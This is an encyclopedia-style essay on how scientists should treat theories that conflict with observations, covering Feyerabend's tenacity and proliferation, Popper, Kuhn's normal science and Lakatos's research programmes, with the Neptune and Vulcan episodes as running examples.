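# Tenacity and proliferation as norms for scientific research programmes

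## What to do with a theory that conflicts with observations

Tenacity and proliferation are two norms in the philosophy of science for how scientists should treat theories in difficulty. Both names come from the Austrian-born philosopher Paul Feyerabend (1924–1994). Under his principle of tenacity, scientists should choose a promising theory and keep developing it despite serious difficulties. Under his principle of proliferation, they should invent and develop theories that contradict the accepted one, even when there is good evidence for it. Charles Sanders Peirce's "method of tenacity" (1877) is a different idea, a way of holding on to a belief by ignoring whatever might raise a doubt about it.

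Every scientific theory conflicts with some observations, so scientists need a policy for handling these conflicts. Philosophers call them anomalies, and also use the word for results that a theory ought to explain but does not. There should be a defensible policy somewhere between dropping every theory at its first anomaly and never dropping any. Since about 1960, philosophers have disagreed over what that policy is and whether it can be stated as a rule. Many of them apply the question to research programmes, the philosopher Imre Lakatos's term for a series of theories with a shared hard core and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions. Scientists in a programme will not give up the hard core, and they change the auxiliary assumptions to protect it.

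### Falsification and shared blame

Karl Popper (1902–1994) gave the simplest answer. He argued that no number of agreeing observations can prove a universal law, but one counter-instance can refute it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality* summarizes falsificationism, which starts from this asymmetry, as directing scientists to reject theories that make false predictions about observable things and replace them with theories that fit all the available evidence. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, published in German in 1934 and in English in 1959, Popper wrote that people who defend even a system as successful as classical mechanics until someone conclusively disproves it have the reverse of the critical attitude proper to a scientist.

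Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, sets out the logic using Kepler's first law, that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus. Let h be this hypothesis and O a statement about what astronomers will observe if h is true.

If h, then O. Not O. Therefore not h.

Modus tollens is a valid form of argument. If astronomers plot many positions of a planet and the positions do not lie on an ellipse of the right kind, Kepler's law is false.

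Newton's theory consists of three laws of motion and a law of gravity, and nobody can derive the position of a planet from those four laws alone. An astronomer also has to assume that only gravity acts on the planets, that the Sun is far heavier than they are, that their pulls on one another are small compared with the Sun's, and that the list of bodies in the solar system is complete. Here T stands for the four laws and A for these auxiliary assumptions.

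If T and A, then O. Not O. Therefore not both T and A.

When a group of statements together implies a false prediction, at least one of them is false, but logic alone does not determine which. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science, made this point in the first years of the twentieth century. He concluded that physics has no crucial experiments, meaning single experiments that decide between two theories. His best-known example is Léon Foucault's finding that light travels slower in water than in air. The wave theory of light predicted this result, while the particle theory predicted that light would travel faster in water. Some contemporaries thought Foucault had refuted the particle theory. Duhem replied that the result counted against the whole system of propositions from which physicists had derived the wrong prediction, and that with enough effort they could have built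 a particle theory of light that agreed with Foucault's result.

Duhem confined his claim to physics, but in 1951 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended it to all knowledge. He described our beliefs as a web that meets experience only at its edges. Suppose someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street goes there and sees none. That person can revise the belief about the houses, beliefs about what brick looks like or which street this is, or, in principle, even a law of logic. Philosophers usually call the combined problem the Duhem–Quine problem, though Gillies considers the joint name something of a misnomer because the two theses differ so much in scope.

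Larry Laudan, an American philosopher of science, describes Quine as holding that a scientist can keep any theory "come what may", and Lakatos and Feyerabend as inferring that successful theories differ from unsuccessful ones only in the talent and resources of their advocates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* reports Laudan's objection that such arguments slide from a weak claim to a much stronger one. A scientist can always make a theory consistent with the observations by changing another assumption, but this does not show that the change is reasonable.

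When a theory conflicts with observations, scientists have to decide what to change. Duhem thought they decide by "good sense". His example was Jean-Baptiste Biot, who had defended the particle theory of light with great ingenuity. Biot gave it up after Foucault's experiment, although logic did not require him to. Quine thought people prefer the change that disturbs the fewest and least central beliefs. Popper never thought that every failed prediction refutes a theory. He proposed that scientists may add a new auxiliary assumption only if it does not make the system as a whole harder to test.

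### Neptune and Vulcan

Two episodes in nineteenth-century astronomy illustrate these answers. By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus, then the most distant known planet, was departing from its calculated path. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier regarded blaming Newton's law of gravity as a last resort, according to *Theoretical terms of contemporary cosmology as intellectual artifacts* (2017), and he had a precedent: Laplace had already explained apparent irregularities in the orbits of Jupiter and Saturn without changing the theory. Le Verrier and, independently, John Couch Adams in England instead gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated the mass and position an eighth would need to cause the deviations. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle, at the Berlin Observatory, found Neptune less than one degree from the position Le Verrier had given him.

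In 1859 Le Verrier found that Mercury's orbit also conflicted with Newton's theory. The orbit's perihelion, its point nearest the Sun, moves slowly round the Sun, and it was moving faster than the theory allowed. He put the excess at 38 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), and Simon Newcomb, with better data, raised the figure to 42.95 in 1882, as *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity* recounts. Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit. Later in 1859 Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor and amateur astronomer, wrote to him that he had watched a small dark spot cross the face of the Sun. Le Verrier travelled to question him, believed him, and in January 1860 announced the planet Vulcan.

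Vulcan does not exist. Le Verrier admitted that the object Lescarbault reported was too light to disturb Mercury as much as observed, yet he went on believing in the planet. The further appearances he predicted did not occur. Over the next two decades observers announced a dozen or more discoveries, none of which anyone replicated, according to Nautilus' *The Lessons of a Ghost Planet*. Astronomers continued to search during solar eclipses until 1908. In 1915 Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity, which replaced Newton's account of gravity altogether, yielded an extra advance in Mercury's perihelion of 42.89 arcseconds per century by Gillies's figures, within the margin of about 2 around Newcomb's 1898 estimate of 41.24.

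Gillies says the two anomalies look very similar. One was resolved by changing an auxiliary assumption and the other by changing the main theory. An astronomer in 1859 could not have used any of the three policies above to tell which kind of case Mercury was. Quine's preference for small changes favours a new planet both times. Popper's restriction permits one both times, since Le Verrier made the Vulcan hypothesis very exposed to refutation by publishing dates on which people should see the planet. Duhem's appeal to good sense would not have helped, because Le Verrier had as much of it as anyone. Duhem's own record is not encouraging either. He had written that Newton's law of gravity was provisional, but in a wartime booklet of 1915 he dismissed Einstein's relativity as an aberration of the German mind.

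The parallel holds well for the decision to keep Newton's theory and search for unseen matter, but less well for the decades that followed. Le Verrier recognized in 1859 that a body heavy enough to disturb Mercury's orbit should have been easy to see, and he thought a belt of small bodies more likely than a single large planet until Lescarbault's letter arrived. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) reworked the calculation and found that a Vulcan with one seventeenth of Mercury's mass could not produce the effect on any realistic orbit. The planet would need 1.6 times Mercury's mass, and people might then have seen it as early as antiquity. An astronomer who still expected to find a single planet in 1880 therefore had a weaker case than Le Verrier had in 1859.

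That still did not disprove Newton's theory. Some astronomers looked for fainter matter near the Sun, and others tried altering the law of gravity, for example by making the force weaken very slightly faster than the inverse square of the distance. Neither approach worked. Astronomers in 1859 could not have switched to general relativity, because nobody had developed it yet.

Lakatos used the history of science as evidence against naive falsificationism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he objected that it makes too much of that history irrational, because it implies that too many scientists clung to hypotheses they should have recognised as refuted. These would include the astronomers of 1845, a year before the discovery of Neptune.

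### Popper's concession

Popper himself saw some value in keeping a theory that conflicts with observations. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) he wrote that dogmatism allows scientists to approach a good theory in stages, by approximation, and that people who accept defeat too easily may never find out that they were very nearly right. He returned to the point in a 1970 essay criticizing Thomas Kuhn, the American historian and philosopher who had defended scientists' reluctance to question the framework they work in. "The dogmatic scientist has an important role to play," Popper wrote, because scientists who give in to criticism too easily will never learn where the real power of their theories lies. He added that Kuhn wanted a different kind of dogmatism, which Popper took to be the rule of a single dogma over long periods.

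Popper also claimed that he had always stressed this. In *Kuhn vs. Popper on Criticism and Dogmatism in Science*, Rowbottom (2011) went through Popper's published work and found only two earlier places where he did so, both in the 1963 book. In passages written over decades, Popper instead urged scientists to try as hard as they could to overthrow their own solutions.

Rowbottom doubts the reason as well, because dogmatism of this kind helps only when the theory is nearly right, and a scientist facing an anomaly does not know whether it is. He also questions whether the advice needs the word "dogmatism", since a researcher can follow a rule such as "do not accept too easily that a theory is false", and check the auxiliary assumptions before blaming the theory, without being dogmatically committed to it. Zuzana Parusnikova objects that Popper has no objective criterion for how much dogmatism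 is proper, and so no way to keep it from spreading.

The objection about how much tenacity is appropriate is the hardest of these to answer. Much the same attachment to Newton's theory led astronomers to Neptune and kept them looking for Vulcan, a planet that does not exist. Rowbottom quotes a partial reply from Alan Musgrave, a philosopher sympathetic to Popper. Musgrave holds that a dogmatic attitude is fruitful only if it leads the scientist to improve the theory until it can meet the counterarguments, rather than merely stick to it. Other people can then assess the work that the attitude produces instead of the scientist's state of mind, but this criterion does not specify how long they should wait for the improvement.

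### Acceptance and pursuit, persons and communities

Staying with a theory can mean accepting it (treating it as the best supported one available) or pursuing it (choosing to work on it). Laudan's *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) gave each its own rule, and made pursuit depend on how fast a line of research is currently solving problems. An anomaly can be a good reason to start work on a rival theory long before it is a reason to believe that theory. An astronomer in 1890 could, without inconsistency, accept Newton's theory and calculate planetary tables with it while working on a modified law of gravity.

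Popper's concession sounds much less paradoxical if he was talking about pursuit. Someone has to keep developing a theory to discover its real power, but they can do this without being certain of it. Rowbottom thinks, though, that commitment sometimes achieves more, because a committed person may explore possibilities that a more even-handed colleague would rule out too early.

What is rational for one scientist may also differ from what is good for a scientific community. Rowbottom argues that Popper and Kuhn both missed this. Each asked how a single scientist should behave and then extended the answer to everyone. Popper wanted all scientists to be critical, and Kuhn wanted all of them to work within the accepted framework except in rare periods of crisis. Rowbottom imagines a field in which every scientist holds some assumption dogmatically, but no assumption is held dogmatically by everyone.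 Every claim is then open to criticism because someone is willing to attack it, even though no scientist is fully critical. The field does need people to judge the resulting disputes, but scientists who are dogmatic only about other things can do that.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that the demands of individual and collective rationality can diverge. In 1860, for example, each astronomer, deciding alone, had good reason to try to explain Mercury's orbit by unseen matter rather than by a new law of gravity. If all of them had done so, nobody would have been working on a new law. A community avoids this by spreading its members over several options, which they can pursue while agreeing about which theory has the best support. Rowbottom then asks how to strike the balance, which depends as much on how many people pursue each option as on logic.

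### Chronology

- **1959:** Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* appears in English.
- **1962:** Kuhn publishes *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*.
- **1963:** Popper's *Conjectures and Refutations* includes his remark that dogmatism can help.
- **1965:** Kuhn, Popper and their critics meet at a colloquium in London.
- **1970:** The papers from the colloquium appear as *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, with Lakatos's long essay on research programmes and Feyerabend's reply to Kuhn.
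- **1975:** Feyerabend publishes *Against Method*.
- **1977:** Laudan separates acceptance from pursuit.
- **1990:** Kitcher publishes a mathematical treatment of how a community should divide its researchers among rival approaches; Michael Strevens develops the subject in 2003.
- **2011:** Rowbottom proposes to settle the dispute between Kuhn and Popper at the level of the group.
- **2012:** Hasok Chang, in *Is Water H2O?*, argues that science should cultivate several systems of practice in each field.
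- **2020s:** Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue intended goals, face the same choice over which of their own lines of research to continue.

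## Kuhn on the need for both tradition and innovation

In 1959 Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who had turned to the history of science, spoke at a University of Utah conference on how to identify scientific talent. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik two years earlier, the United States government was responding by spending heavily on science education, and psychologists wanted to know what makes a scientist creative. Speakers at the conference praised divergent thinking, by which they meant the freedom to entertain new possibilities and go off in different directions. The psychologist J. P. Guilford had written in 1950 that mass education discourages creative personalities because it stresses conformity.

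Kuhn told this audience that creative science depends as much on convergent thinking, in which people use shared methods to work towards an agreed kind of answer, as on divergent thinking. Kindi says in *Thomas Kuhn and why radicals need tradition* that Kuhn introduced this claim as a divergent idea of his own. He called the lecture "The Essential Tension" because the two ways of thinking pull against each other, and he held that the scientific community and the individual scientist each need both. He thought that people who break with a scientific tradition have usually worked deep inside it first.

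Kuhn drew much of his evidence from scientific education. Students of physics or chemistry learned from textbooks, solved problems much like those the textbooks had already solved, and rarely read original papers before they began research. If Guilford was right, such training ought to produce conformists. Yet the fields that trained people this way had also repeatedly replaced their basic theories. Kuhn contrasted them with the study of light before Newton, when several schools each argued from their own foundations. Divergent thinking about light was plentiful in those centuries, but the field made less progress than it did after Newton gave it a common starting point. The comparison is suggestive, though it cannot separate the effect of training from other differences between an established science and a young one, such as better instruments. Researchers did not test the tension between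 tradition and innovation statistically until decades later.

Kuhn put the point more provocatively at an Oxford symposium in 1961, in a talk published in 1963 as "The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research". He granted that preconceptions and resistance to new ideas could easily stifle progress, but he still thought research depended on them. He described dogmatic commitment as "instrumental in making the sciences the most consistently revolutionary of all human activities", and set out the mechanism behind this claim most fully in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962).

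### From commitment to crisis

Kuhn used the term "normal science" for research that solves problems within a framework researchers do not question, and he called the framework a paradigm. Early reviewers complained that he used "paradigm" for almost anything, from a whole theory to a single instrument. Wray notes in *The Impact of The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that Kuhn eventually restricted the word to the model solutions that scientists imitate when they meet a new problem. Kepler's treatment of the orbit of Mars, for example, became a template for the orbits of other planets, moons and eventually comets.

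Commitment to a paradigm makes detailed work possible, because scientists who take the basic theory for granted do not have to keep defending it. Kuhn's paper in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970) gives examples of such work: a chemist guesses that an unknown substance contains the salt of a rare earth, or a biologist guesses that something in the diet is making the laboratory rats fat. Scientists test these guesses, often severely. If a guess fails, colleagues conclude that the scientist has not solved the puzzle, and they do not question the accepted theory. Kuhn compared a scientist who blames the theory to a carpenter who blames his tools.

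Detailed work makes anomalies visible. Scientists can notice that something has gone wrong only if they know precisely what should have happened, and Kuhn thought a more precise and far-reaching paradigm was a more sensitive indicator of anomalies. For example, nobody could have noticed the small excess in the movement of Mercury's perihelion without first using Newton's theory to calculate the effects of all the other planets. The same calculations located the problem by showing that the theory worked nearly everywhere else.

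Most anomalies never threaten the theory. In *The Response to Crisis*, the eighth chapter of *Structure*, Kuhn described how Newton's theory gave only half the observed motion of the Moon's perigee, its closest point to the Earth. The discrepancy lasted about sixty years. A few people proposed changing the inverse-square law, but hardly anyone took them seriously, and in 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the mathematics of the application was wrong. Kuhn argued that a scientist who stops to examine every anomaly will seldom finish any significant work.

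A few anomalies do lead to a crisis, in which members of the field begin to doubt the paradigm itself. Kuhn thought there was probably no general answer to why some anomalies have this effect and others don't. An anomaly may conflict with a very basic assumption, as the failure to detect the Earth's motion through the ether did for physicists who accepted Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. It may hinder a practical task, as the errors of Ptolemy's astronomy hindered the design of the calendar. Or it may simply have lasted a long time. Leading scientists then give the problem more and more of their attention, and when they still cannot solve it, they produce many modified versions of the paradigm, each partly successful. The rules of normal research become looser because practitioners no longer quite agree what the paradigm is. During the confusion that preceded quantum mechanics, Wolfgang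 Pauli wrote to a friend that he wished he had been a movie comedian and had never heard of physics. Within five months, Werner Heisenberg's new mechanics had given him hope again.

Crises end in one of three ways. Normal science may solve the problem after all, scientists may set it aside for a later generation, or a new candidate for paradigm may appear and its supporters fight for its acceptance. According to Kuhn, scientists never abandon a paradigm without another to replace it, so they always decide by comparing the two theories with each other as well as with nature. He thought anyone who gave up the old theory without replacing it had given up science.

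Nineteenth-century astronomers fit this last claim, since they kept Newton's theory when they had nothing better. The rest of the sequence fits Mercury less well. The anomaly was precise, well known and about half a century old, yet it did not cause a crisis. Kuhn wrote that general relativity removed it after a crisis in which it had played no part. He also acknowledged cases in which the new theory came very early. Antoine Lavoisier gave the French Academy a sealed note less than a year after the first careful work on weights under the phlogiston theory of combustion, before the full extent of that theory's trouble was apparent. Thomas Young published his first accounts of the wave theory of light when the crisis in optics had hardly begun. Kuhn answered that even a minor breakdown can give someone a new way of looking at the field. That is plausible, but it weakens the mechanism considerably,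 because almost any theory has a minor breakdown somewhere.

Kuhn's mechanism also gives an individual scientist little guidance about when to abandon a paradigm. The motions of the Moon's perigee and Mercury's perihelion were both stubborn discrepancies in Newtonian theory, but patience was the right response only in the Moon's case. Kuhn knew this, and by the 1970s he had come to think the lack of a rule was useful.

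### Shared values and the spreading of risk

*Structure* had included the statement that a historian can find people who were unreasonable to resist a new theory for as long as they did, but can never find a point at which resistance becomes illogical or unscientific. Critics took Kuhn to be saying that scientists change theories through "mob psychology". Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, a paper he published in 1977, called this a total misunderstanding, and set out five quite ordinary standards that scientists share:

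- **Accuracy:** what follows from the theory agrees with existing experiments and observations.
- **Consistency:** the theory does not contradict itself or other accepted theories about related matters.
- **Scope:** it explains much more than the observations it was originally meant to explain.
- **Simplicity:** it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected.
- **Fruitfulness:** it leads to new phenomena, or to relationships nobody had noticed among known ones.

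Two scientists can accept all five standards and still choose different theories, because each standard is imprecise and the standards often conflict. Copernicus's astronomy, in which the Earth moves round the Sun, was no more accurate than Ptolemy's Earth-centred system until Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. Consistency counted heavily against it, because the physics of the time used a stationary Earth to explain how stones fall and how water pumps work. Whether it was simpler depended on the task. Calculating a planet's position on a given night took about as much work with either system. Explaining only the general pattern of the motions, including the way planets sometimes appear to move backwards, took one circle per planet in Copernicus's system and two in Ptolemy's. Kepler and Galileo cared about this second kind of simplicity, although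 professional astronomers made their living by calculation.

Philosophers had hoped to replace scientists' individual judgments with a rule that would tell every rational scientist which theory to choose. Kuhn argued that science would do worse if they succeeded. Suppose all scientists score theories by one formula and move to a new theory once its score passes a fixed threshold. If the threshold is low, they will all rush to each attractive new theory, and nobody will stay to defend the older one. If the threshold is high, nobody will work on a new theory while it is still crude, so nobody will develop it far enough to pass. When scientists instead weigh shared values differently, a few move early and test the new theory by working on it, while others find out how much more the old one can do. This spreads the community's risk without any individual having to intend it.

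The argument first appeared in the 1970 Postscript to *Structure*, where Kuhn observed that normal methods resolve most anomalies and that most new theories turn out to be wrong. A community would get nothing done if everyone treated each anomaly as a crisis, but it would have few or no revolutions if nobody did. Fred D'Agostino, in *Kuhn's Risk-Spreading Argument and the Organization of Scientific Communities* (2012), counts the argument among Kuhn's most profound and regrets its neglect. Kitcher's 1990 model of how a community should divide its researchers developed from the 1977 paper.

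The risk-spreading argument is strongest as a claim about pursuit, that is, about which theories scientists work on. Kepler had to work on Copernicus's system before it could become more accurate than its rival, but he did not need to believe that the existing evidence already favoured it. Kuhn wrote mostly about choosing theories and did not separate accepting a theory from pursuing it. If the two are separate, a community can spread its risk without much disagreement about the evidence, for instance because its members expect different theories to do well later. A shared rule for acceptance would then do less harm than Kuhn feared.

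Samir Okasha raised a more technical difficulty, based on a theorem Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951. Arrow showed that no method can combine several voters' rankings of three or more candidates into a single group ranking while meeting a few reasonable conditions. Okasha treated accuracy, simplicity and the other values as the voters and rival theories as the candidates. The shared values would then be unable to determine a choice at all, whereas Kuhn had claimed only that they do not fully determine it. Marcoci and Nguyen, in *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice*, reply that this threat disappears once we take seriously the subjective role Kuhn gave to individual scientists.

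According to Wray, Laudan granted in 1984 that Kuhn's model correctly predicts frequent disagreement among scientists, but he could not see how it explains the end of any dispute. Kuhn's answer was that early converts improve the new theory until it appeals to colleagues who weigh the values differently. This works when the new theory does better on most of the values. When it does better on some values and worse on others, the values alone do not explain why a field would reach agreement, and *Thomas Kuhn's Theory of Rationality* treats the formation of consensus as a remaining problem for Kuhn's view.

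### Objections to normal science

At the 1965 London colloquium, Popper agreed that normal science exists but thought it was a danger to science and even to civilization. He felt sorry for the normal scientist, who in his view had been badly taught and had learned a technique without asking why it works. Kuhn's paper for the colloquium already contained part of a reply. Tests like the 1919 eclipse expedition, which checked Einstein's prediction about the bending of starlight, were among Popper's favourite examples. Kuhn pointed out that such tests are rare, that they usually happen because a field is already in crisis or a rival theory exists, and that normal science shows scientists which points to test and how. In his later response to his critics, Kuhn described the dispute as one about strategy. Popper and his followers wanted scientists to criticize and produce alternatives at all times,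 while Kuhn wanted them to do so only on special occasions.

Popper's colleague John Watkins doubted that Kuhn's normal science could ever produce a revolution. He argued that if a paradigm has a monopoly over scientists' thinking, and they go directly from one paradigm to the next, the new one has to appear almost instantly. But major theories take years to build, so somebody must have been thinking heretically while the old paradigm still prevailed. The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins had made a similar complaint in a 1964 review. He found it hard to see how data could ever overturn scientists' expectations if paradigms control how they interpret the data.

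Kuhn answers Sahlins well, since a precise expectation is easier to prove wrong than a vague one. He answers Watkins only in part. The rules loosen during a crisis, which gives people time to build a new theory, but Lavoisier and Young began theirs before their fields were in an acknowledged crisis. Their cases suggest that some scientists worked outside the consensus during what Kuhn would have called normal science.

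Feyerabend took this further and doubted that normal science and revolution are separate periods. He thought scientists hold on to theories and invent rivals to them at the same time, and he later made each practice into a principle. His example was nineteenth-century physics, where mechanics, the theory of heat and the electromagnetic theory of Faraday and Maxwell coexisted but gave incompatible pictures of the world. He believed the conflicts between them helped bring down classical physics. Popper had made a related point about theories of matter, several of which had competed since antiquity.

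In the 1970 Postscript, Kuhn responded to the case of matter by saying that a paradigm governs a group of practitioners rather than a subject. No single scientific community specialised in the theory of matter until about 1920. Chemists in the early nineteenth century shared the laws of combining proportions from John Dalton's atomic theory, and could use them in their daily work while arguing fiercely about whether atoms exist. A community in Kuhn's sense might have a hundred members or fewer, and a revolution in one could leave neighbouring communities unaffected.

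On this reply, normal science still describes small specialist groups. Feyerabend also gets much of what he wanted, because a large field such as physics will then usually contain both settled groups and groups in dispute. In 1998 the physicist Steven Weinberg was impressed by Kuhn's argument that normal science is an essential phase of progress, but he found the description of revolutions "seriously misleading" because it made changing one's theory look more like a religious conversion than an exercise of reason.

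### Teams and interdisciplinary research

Kuhn drew his examples mostly from physics, astronomy and chemistry, and from periods when individuals did much of the important work. The historian Joel Isaac, reviewing the fiftieth-anniversary edition of *Structure*, doubted that the book's claims about experiment and theory change obviously apply to biotechnology, information science or computer simulation.

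Andersen (2024), in *Essential Tensions in Twenty-First-Century Science*, makes the most direct case that Kuhn's argument for the essential tension may not hold for increasingly collaborative and interdisciplinary research. She argues that Kuhn assumed individual scientists working within isolated disciplines, and that the force of his argument depends on how scientists organize their teams. In 1959 Kuhn wanted each scientist to be both a traditionalist and an iconoclast. A team can divide these roles, with one member knowing the established methods thoroughly and another questioning them, but this helps only if the first is willing to listen to the second.

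Anomalies are harder to detect in interdisciplinary work. Andersen also describes a second tension there, between the independence a researcher needs to criticize a claim and the trust that collaborators from different fields must place in one another. A biologist who relies on a colleague's statistical model may not know precisely what the model should predict, and so may miss a result that should worry them both. Kuhn's mechanism depends on someone having that knowledge. Ordinary training in a single discipline produces many such people, but a mixed team may have only one, or none who understands how the parts fit together.

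## Lakatos on progressive and degenerating research programmes

Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) charged Kuhn with making theory change a matter of "mob psychology". Lakatos left Hungary after Soviet troops crushed the 1956 uprising, and from 1960 he taught in Popper's department at the London School of Economics. He agreed with Kuhn that scientists often keep theories that conflict with observations, and he thought they were often right to. But he wanted an objective standard for telling justified persistence from stubbornness, which Kuhn had not supplied.

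Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, argued that philosophers should assess series of theories rather than the single theories they had been assessing. Every theory conflicts with something, so a conflict is a poor measure of its quality. Scientists produce new theories as they deal with these conflicts, and Lakatos called the resulting series, together with the plan behind it, a research programme. He developed the idea at length in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970).

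### The parts of a programme

The hard core of Newton's programme, which its members will not give up, is the three laws of motion and the law of gravity. The protective belt is all the other assumptions they need to derive predictions, such as the number of planets, their masses and how telescopes work. When a prediction fails, they change something in the belt and leave the core alone.

Lakatos called this policy the negative heuristic, a heuristic being a guide to research. Duhem had shown that logic does not determine which assumption to blame for a failed prediction, and the negative heuristic is a decision about where to put the blame. Popper had already let scientists agree on which observation reports to treat as beyond dispute, and Lakatos extended this to a few general laws.

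The positive heuristic is a partly worked-out plan for developing the protective belt. In Lakatos's account, Newton began with one point-like planet moving round a fixed, point-like Sun. His own third law rules this model out, because the planet must pull on the Sun as hard as the Sun pulls on the planet, so he let both revolve round their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, at first with no forces between them. Next he replaced the points with balls, since a point with mass would be infinitely dense. Lakatos thought the difficult mathematics of this step delayed the *Principia* by more than a decade. Later Newton let the balls spin, added forces between the planets and considered bulging planets.

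Newton made the early changes for theoretical reasons, not because of any observation. He knew that his first models were false and roughly how he would replace them, so he would have learned little from a conflict between one of them and the data. Lakatos therefore thought that scientists in a strong programme can reasonably list their anomalies and put them aside. Scientists have to concentrate on anomalies only if they never had a plan for replacing their models or have run out of ideas for continuing it.

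Lakatos illustrated the negative heuristic with an invented story. A planet strays from its calculated path, and a Newtonian astronomer suggests that a small unseen planet is disturbing it. Nobody can find the small planet, so he suggests that a cloud of dust hides it. A satellite finds no cloud, so he suggests that something interfered with the satellite's instruments. In the 1968 paper, this last suggestion may turn out to be correct, and Lakatos calls the whole episode an outstanding success. When he first tells the story in the 1970 paper, the searches find nothing and everyone forgets the matter. The astronomer is equally tenacious in both versions, so Lakatos needed something other than tenacity to tell good research from bad.

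### Progress, degeneration and ad hoc changes

Take a series of theories T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. Scientists make each one by changing the belt of the theory before it, usually to remove an anomaly, and each has to retain whatever its predecessor got right. Lakatos then applied two tests:

- The series is theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts some novel fact, meaning one that earlier knowledge made improbable or ruled out.
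- It is empirically progressive if observations confirm some of these predictions.

A programme that passes both tests is progressive, and any other programme is degenerating. In the clearest case of degeneration, scientists only adjust their theories to fit known facts. Lakatos's definition also covers a programme whose new predictions keep failing. He required theoretical progress at every step, because anyone can check it by examining the new theory, but empirical progress only now and then, because confirmation may take a very long time.

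Le Verrier's proposals of Neptune and Vulcan illustrate the tests. Each changed the protective belt and predicted an object that nobody had identified, so each was theoretically progressive. Only the Neptune proposal was also empirically progressive, because Galle found Neptune and nobody found Vulcan. An astronomer comparing the two proposals before anyone had searched would have had to rate them equally.

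Marxism was Lakatos's favourite example of degeneration. Marxists had predicted that the working class would become poorer, that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialized society, and that socialist countries would have no conflicts of interest with one another. When these predictions failed, Marxists explained each failure afterwards, for instance by using a theory of imperialism to account for rising living standards. Lakatos had a personal stake in this verdict. He had been a committed Stalinist in Hungary, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he later wanted a criterion that would classify Soviet Marxism as non-scientific. His stake does not make the verdict wrong, but it is a reason to look for examples in which he had no such interest.

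Scientists often reject a change to a theory as "ad hoc", and Lakatos distinguished three things they can mean by this. The change may predict nothing new, or it may predict something new that turns out to be false. It may also make successful predictions but have no connection with the programme's positive heuristic, which makes the theory a patchwork. He cited Max Planck's radiation formula of 1900 as an example of such a patch, and he thought much of the social psychology of his day consisted of patches that statistical techniques made to look like progress.

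People who do not separate these complaints can misjudge a case. George FitzGerald in 1889 and Hendrik Lorentz in 1892 each proposed that bodies contract as they move through the ether, to explain why Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had failed to detect the Earth's motion through it. Popper said that nobody could test this change independently. But experimenters had tested FitzGerald's version and refuted it, so on Lakatos's account it had made a new prediction that failed. Popper admitted the mistake when Adolf Grünbaum pointed it out, though he still thought the contraction hypothesis more ad hoc than Einstein's theory.

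A verdict of degeneration can also be premature. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, examined the programme that explains differences in average IQ between groups by their environments. He judged it to be degenerating compared with the programme that explains those differences by heredity. In 1987 James Flynn reported that later generations had scored so much higher than earlier generations of the same populations that heredity could not explain the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this put the environmental programme ahead and calls the episode "at least a bit embarrassing". The episode is consistent with Lakatos's definitions, because he always allowed that a degenerating programme might recover. His critics asked what use the verdict is if the programme might recover, and how long anyone should wait for that to happen.

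### What counts as a novel fact

Both tests depend on what counts as "novel". Lakatos at first judged novelty mainly by date. A fact was novel if nobody knew it before the theory predicted it and no rival programme predicted it either. The standard example is the bending of starlight near the Sun, which astronomers measured during the eclipse of 1919. Such facts deserve special weight because a scientist can adjust a theory to fit a known fact but not one that nobody has discovered yet.

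Judging novelty by date would give general relativity no credit for explaining the excess motion of Mercury's perihelion in 1915, because astronomers had known about it since 1859. Most physicists thought the theory deserved a good deal of credit. Elie Zahar proposed a different criterion, under which a known fact can still be novel for a programme if scientists did not use it to build the theory that explains it. Lakatos accepted this change in a paper on Copernicus that he wrote with Zahar, which appeared in 1976, after Lakatos's death.

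| Explanation | Fact already known? | Used to build the explanation? | Novel by date? | Novel by Zahar's criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlight bending, by general relativity | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mercury's excess motion, by general relativity | Yes | No, according to Zahar | No | Yes |
| Mercury's excess motion, by Vulcan | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The choice of criterion changes the verdict in the middle row. If novelty is judged by date, Mercury is no reason to call Einstein's programme more progressive than Newton's, and Einstein's supporters have to rely on other evidence, such as the starlight. By Zahar's criterion, Mercury counts strongly in Einstein's favour.

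The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states Zahar's condition only for the hard core, so that a fact counts as novel if scientists did not devise the core to explain it. Taken literally, this is too generous. Newton did not devise his laws to explain the anomaly in Mercury's motion that Le Verrier found in 1859, so Newtonians could have claimed it as a novel fact by inventing a planet of the right size. The condition must also cover the auxiliary assumptions.

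Zahar's criterion is fairer than one based on the date, but harder to apply, because it requires evidence about how a scientist arrived at a theory. Einstein knew about Mercury's anomaly and had hoped to explain it while working on general relativity. Zahar's argument therefore depends on the claim that Einstein did not use the anomaly to build the theory, and Einstein's awareness of it does not settle whether he did.

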